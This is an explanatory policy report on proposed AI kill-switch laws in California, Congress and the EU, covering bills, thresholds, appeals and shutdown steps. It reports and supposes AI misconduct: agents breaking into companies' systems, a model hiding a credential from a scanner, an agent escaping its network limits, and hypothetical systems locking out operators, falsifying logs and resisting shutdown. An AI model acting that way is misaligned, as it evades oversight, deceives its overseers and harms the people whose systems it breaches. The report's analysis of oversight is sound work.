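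California Governor Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not itself require anyone to build a kill switch. The agency had to consider whether requiring one would be feasible and effective, and whether to have an independent organisation verify it "on an ongoing basis".

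Ongoing checks matter because developers keep changing their serving systems. A switch that reaches every server in March may miss servers that engineers add in April. But the state still has to set up a system for approving organisations to do these checks, and the order gives it until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria.

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told reporters that SB 1047 was more specific than the order, because it would have required safeguards before training began. The timing matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking in July.

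Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

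California would order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state could also order one when a company was unable to act, and that the order would stay in force during a court challenge. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

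The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Officials can't order a shutdown until they learn of the danger, so if a company took the full 15 days to report, the order could come long after the damage was done. Even 24 hours is too slow if an agent can copy a model's weights in minutes, so the company would still have to decide first whether to shut the system down.

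Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences.

The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

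### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, and U.S. House of Representatives records list it as H.R. 9917. The text that Lieu posted, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

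- stop inference by its AI system
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Inference and access are separate items on the list, so being able to close only the public service would not be enough. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system's output, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require the Secretary to adopt any of these.

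The bill does not require companies to test the switch or hold drills. Officials would have to check that a shutdown had worked, but only after they had ordered one and the company had confirmed it. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so companies might have to build the switch before they saw the guidance.

The lack of testing is a bigger problem because, under another clause, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its switch and repairs the faults it finds, but it may also protect one that never tests, because the 30 days may not start until an emergency reveals the fault. A yearly test with an outside observer would close most of this gap.

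### Which companies and incidents it covers

Press reports differ on which companies would have to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. Politico's article, which Ted Lieu's office reposted as *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, gives the same two figures but is less clear that a company must meet both thresholds.

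The bill's text supports the reading that a company must meet both the cost and revenue thresholds to be covered. It defines covered technology by the cost of the computing used to develop it, and counts only revenue from "such technology". A company would therefore be exempt if it earned $400 million from a model that cost $150 million in computing, or $2 billion from a model that cost $60 million. To be covered, the company must also offer the technology to others, for example through a programming interface.

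Revenue is measured over the previous calendar year, so a new company could run a very capable model for months before the duty applied. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close such gaps.

The Secretary could order a company to act only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
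- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill excludes events during red-teaming, in which testers attack a model in a controlled environment, and during "other structured testing", which it does not define. The table applies these definitions to five cases from 2025 and 2026.

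| Case | Would it probably count? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a hacking test | Unclear, because it began in a structured test but spread far outside it |
| An agent in training gets past its network limits and uses a public chatbot | Unclear, because training is not testing, but the agent was pursuing its assigned goal |
| An internal model splits a login credential to get it past a scanner | Yes, as concealment, if it happened outside a test |
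| Amazon's researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | No, because people bypassed the safeguards and nobody lost control of the model |
| GPT-4o flatters users and urges impulsive actions | No, unless it caused enough deaths or damage |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the June order against Anthropic. But OpenAI could argue that the exemption for tests covers the break-in, and the bill would probably not have let the Secretary switch off Fable 5. Congress could make the bill cover such break-ins by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

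The thresholds are also uneven. A model meets the definition of concealment if it hides one trivial action from a monitor, yet $90 million of accidental damage falls below the damage threshold. Low thresholds for concealment and loss of control make some sense, because they let officials act before anyone gets hurt. But they also rely heavily on the Secretary's judgement about which cases deserve an order.

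### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before ordering action, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied.

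A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the model would stay off in the meantime. If an order arrived at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the company could file its petition as late as 5 p.m. on Sunday, and the Secretary would then have until the following Friday to answer. Without an answer by then, the petition would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

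The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must show before it can restart the model. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June. An order could instead expire after, say, seven days unless officials renewed it and listed the tests that the company still had to pass.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. One day's maximum fine for defying an order would equal about two weeks' revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day, but only three and a half hours' revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. The Secretary could impose fines only after notice and the chance of a hearing, so they might do little to speed up a shutdown on the first night. For a very large company, the threat of a lawsuit by the Attorney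 General, which the bill also allows, may matter more.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

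The objection left the bill to compete for time in the ordinary legislative process, without a decision on its merits. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills, including Kennedy's.

Other bills would put the Commerce Department in charge instead of Homeland Security. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), members of both parties introduced that bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act, and the House sent it to two committees. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator within Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before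 releasing an advanced model. None of these bills was law on 4 December.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). This power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.

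The power covers only the European market, so a company could probably obey a withdrawal order by blocking customers in Europe while the same weights kept running in Texas. Such an order would be easier to apply narrowly than the American order in June, because it would depend on users' location instead of their nationality. But Europeans would still be exposed to anything an agent running elsewhere did over the internet.

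Because the Act focuses on models on the market, it is also doubtful whether it covers internal ones. Companies must report serious incidents involving the most powerful models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. OpenAI maintains that the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal and never on the market, so it is unsettled whether the reporting duty applied. It is similarly doubtful whether a power to withdraw a model from the market covers a model that was never placed on it.

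The AI Office publishes nothing on whether the Commission has used its powers, so its publications don't yet show how quickly the Commission would decide or how quickly a company would comply.

### The case for giving officials the power

Lieu and Moran argue that the government needs clear authority and process, and they call the use of export law in June awkward. Rozenshtein, who warned that month about export controls keeping researchers from their own model, reached a similar view. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. If officials will find a way to stop a model anyway, a law that sets conditions and allows appeals is better than another improvised order.

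Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown decision with the developer, which may have too little incentive to act in time because outsiders may bear most of the harm from a late shutdown. A company may also control the evidence. When two members of Congress asked OpenAI about the July break-in, it answered their letter but did not hand over the logs.

Supporters also point to a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted to require developers to have a shutdown capability. That result supports requiring the capability, but it is little evidence of whether voters want the federal government to control it.

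Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects customers to trust a developer more with important work if it can reliably stop its agents. This too is an argument for the capability itself, since a customer could reasonably value a developer's ability to stop its agents and still worry that an official might use it.

### Misuse and mistaken orders

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or to favour its competitors. This risk is plausible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude when it ordered the company to restrict Fable 5. Even without ordering a shutdown, officials could threaten one to influence what a company builds or which customers it serves.

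A statutory process reduces this risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an identifiable incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would allow a court to review the order. Its consultation requirement is weaker than it looks because the president appoints all three officials involved. A stronger version would require written reasons from the Secretary within a day and a judge's confirmation of the order within a few days. The model could stay off while the judge decided, so these requirements would not delay a shutdown in a genuine emergency.

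Officials acting in good faith may also be wrong. Ryoji Morii, founder of Insynergy, argues in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that a legal kill switch works only if someone can tell in real time that a model has crossed the threshold for shutdown, and clearly records why they stopped it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar point about the American proposals, which assume that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe.

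Even insiders find it hard to judge warnings. OpenAI's staff misjudged them in June, and officials in Washington would usually know less. Outside verifiers who already work with a company could tell officials whether an alarm is credible. California's proposal would make such verifiers available, while the AI Kill Switch Act provides for inspection only after an order.

### Disruption and graded orders

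Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad. He argued that AI will soon be in so many products that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines or the software doctors use to check prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue and cost thresholds avoid much of this problem. But a prescription checker may run on a frontier model that the Act covers, and a shutdown order against that model would still stop the checker.

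Graded orders are the usual answer to this problem. Suppose a model's agents seem to be attempting 1,000 break-ins an hour, and officials need six hours to find out whether the alarm is real. Ordering the company to slow the model by 90% would cut the attempts in that time from 6,000 to about 600, while hospitals would keep a slow service. But slowing a model does little if a single attempt could be disastrous, and a slowed model may be useless to a hospital that needs answers within seconds.

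The main reason to require graded controls is that officials can choose a mild order only if the company has built the means to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act only tells the Secretary to consider such controls, so a company might build a complete off switch and little else. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

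### Attacks on the switch

A control that can cut off millions of users is an attractive target for criminals and hostile states, who might steal the credentials that operate it or forge a government order on a Friday night, when few people are available to check. A Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), predicts that a mandated switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent.

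Under the American proposals, officials would send a shutdown order to the company, and the company's staff would carry it out. The government would have no direct control over the servers. Staff could confirm an order by calling back on a number agreed in advance, and a full shutdown could require two people's approval. These checks would take minutes, which is acceptable when a government order has already taken hours. Outside verifiers could try to break into the shutdown controls as part of their regular tests.

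The model might also interfere with the shutdown mechanism. The op-ed describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Cutting the power would not require those passwords.

### Copies and computers beyond an order's reach

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Officials also might not know which building the system was running in, and backup generators or batteries could keep that building going. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

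Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps:

1. People or programs detect the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The government forces network companies to cut the connection.
6. The government or a utility cuts off grid power.

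Each step is a fallback for the ones before it, but they can fail together. A capable system could falsify its monitoring data, deceive the people who would order a shutdown, and interfere with the computers that would carry it out.

In one scenario, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer can't shut the agent down because it doesn't control the machines.

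The AI Kill Switch Act would probably be hard to apply in this case. It covers companies with at least $500 million of revenue from the technology, which a mid-sized firm is unlikely to have. The developer might well meet that threshold, but an order to the developer would not affect machines it doesn't control. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring large developers to keep a way to shut down every copy they license, or by extending the duty to the companies that rent out the machines. California's recommendations move toward the second option by involving cloud providers in the planning.

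National borders limit shutdown orders in a similar way. A US order can stop an American company's service everywhere, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, but American officials can't compel a data centre abroad that has no connection to the United States. No order can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

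Some critics, including Smith (2026) in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, conclude that governments should concentrate on containment, which limits what a system can reach before anything goes wrong. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies have no single way to shut systems down, so they are combining detection with ways to stop agents and cut off the resources they need.

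Containment and shutdown powers work better together, because containment keeps an agent on machines that someone can switch off, and a shutdown order deals with a company that refuses to do so. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. To address this, a law could require companies to keep an up-to-date list of everywhere each model runs, including licensed copies, and to prove in regular tests that they can stop it in all of those places.
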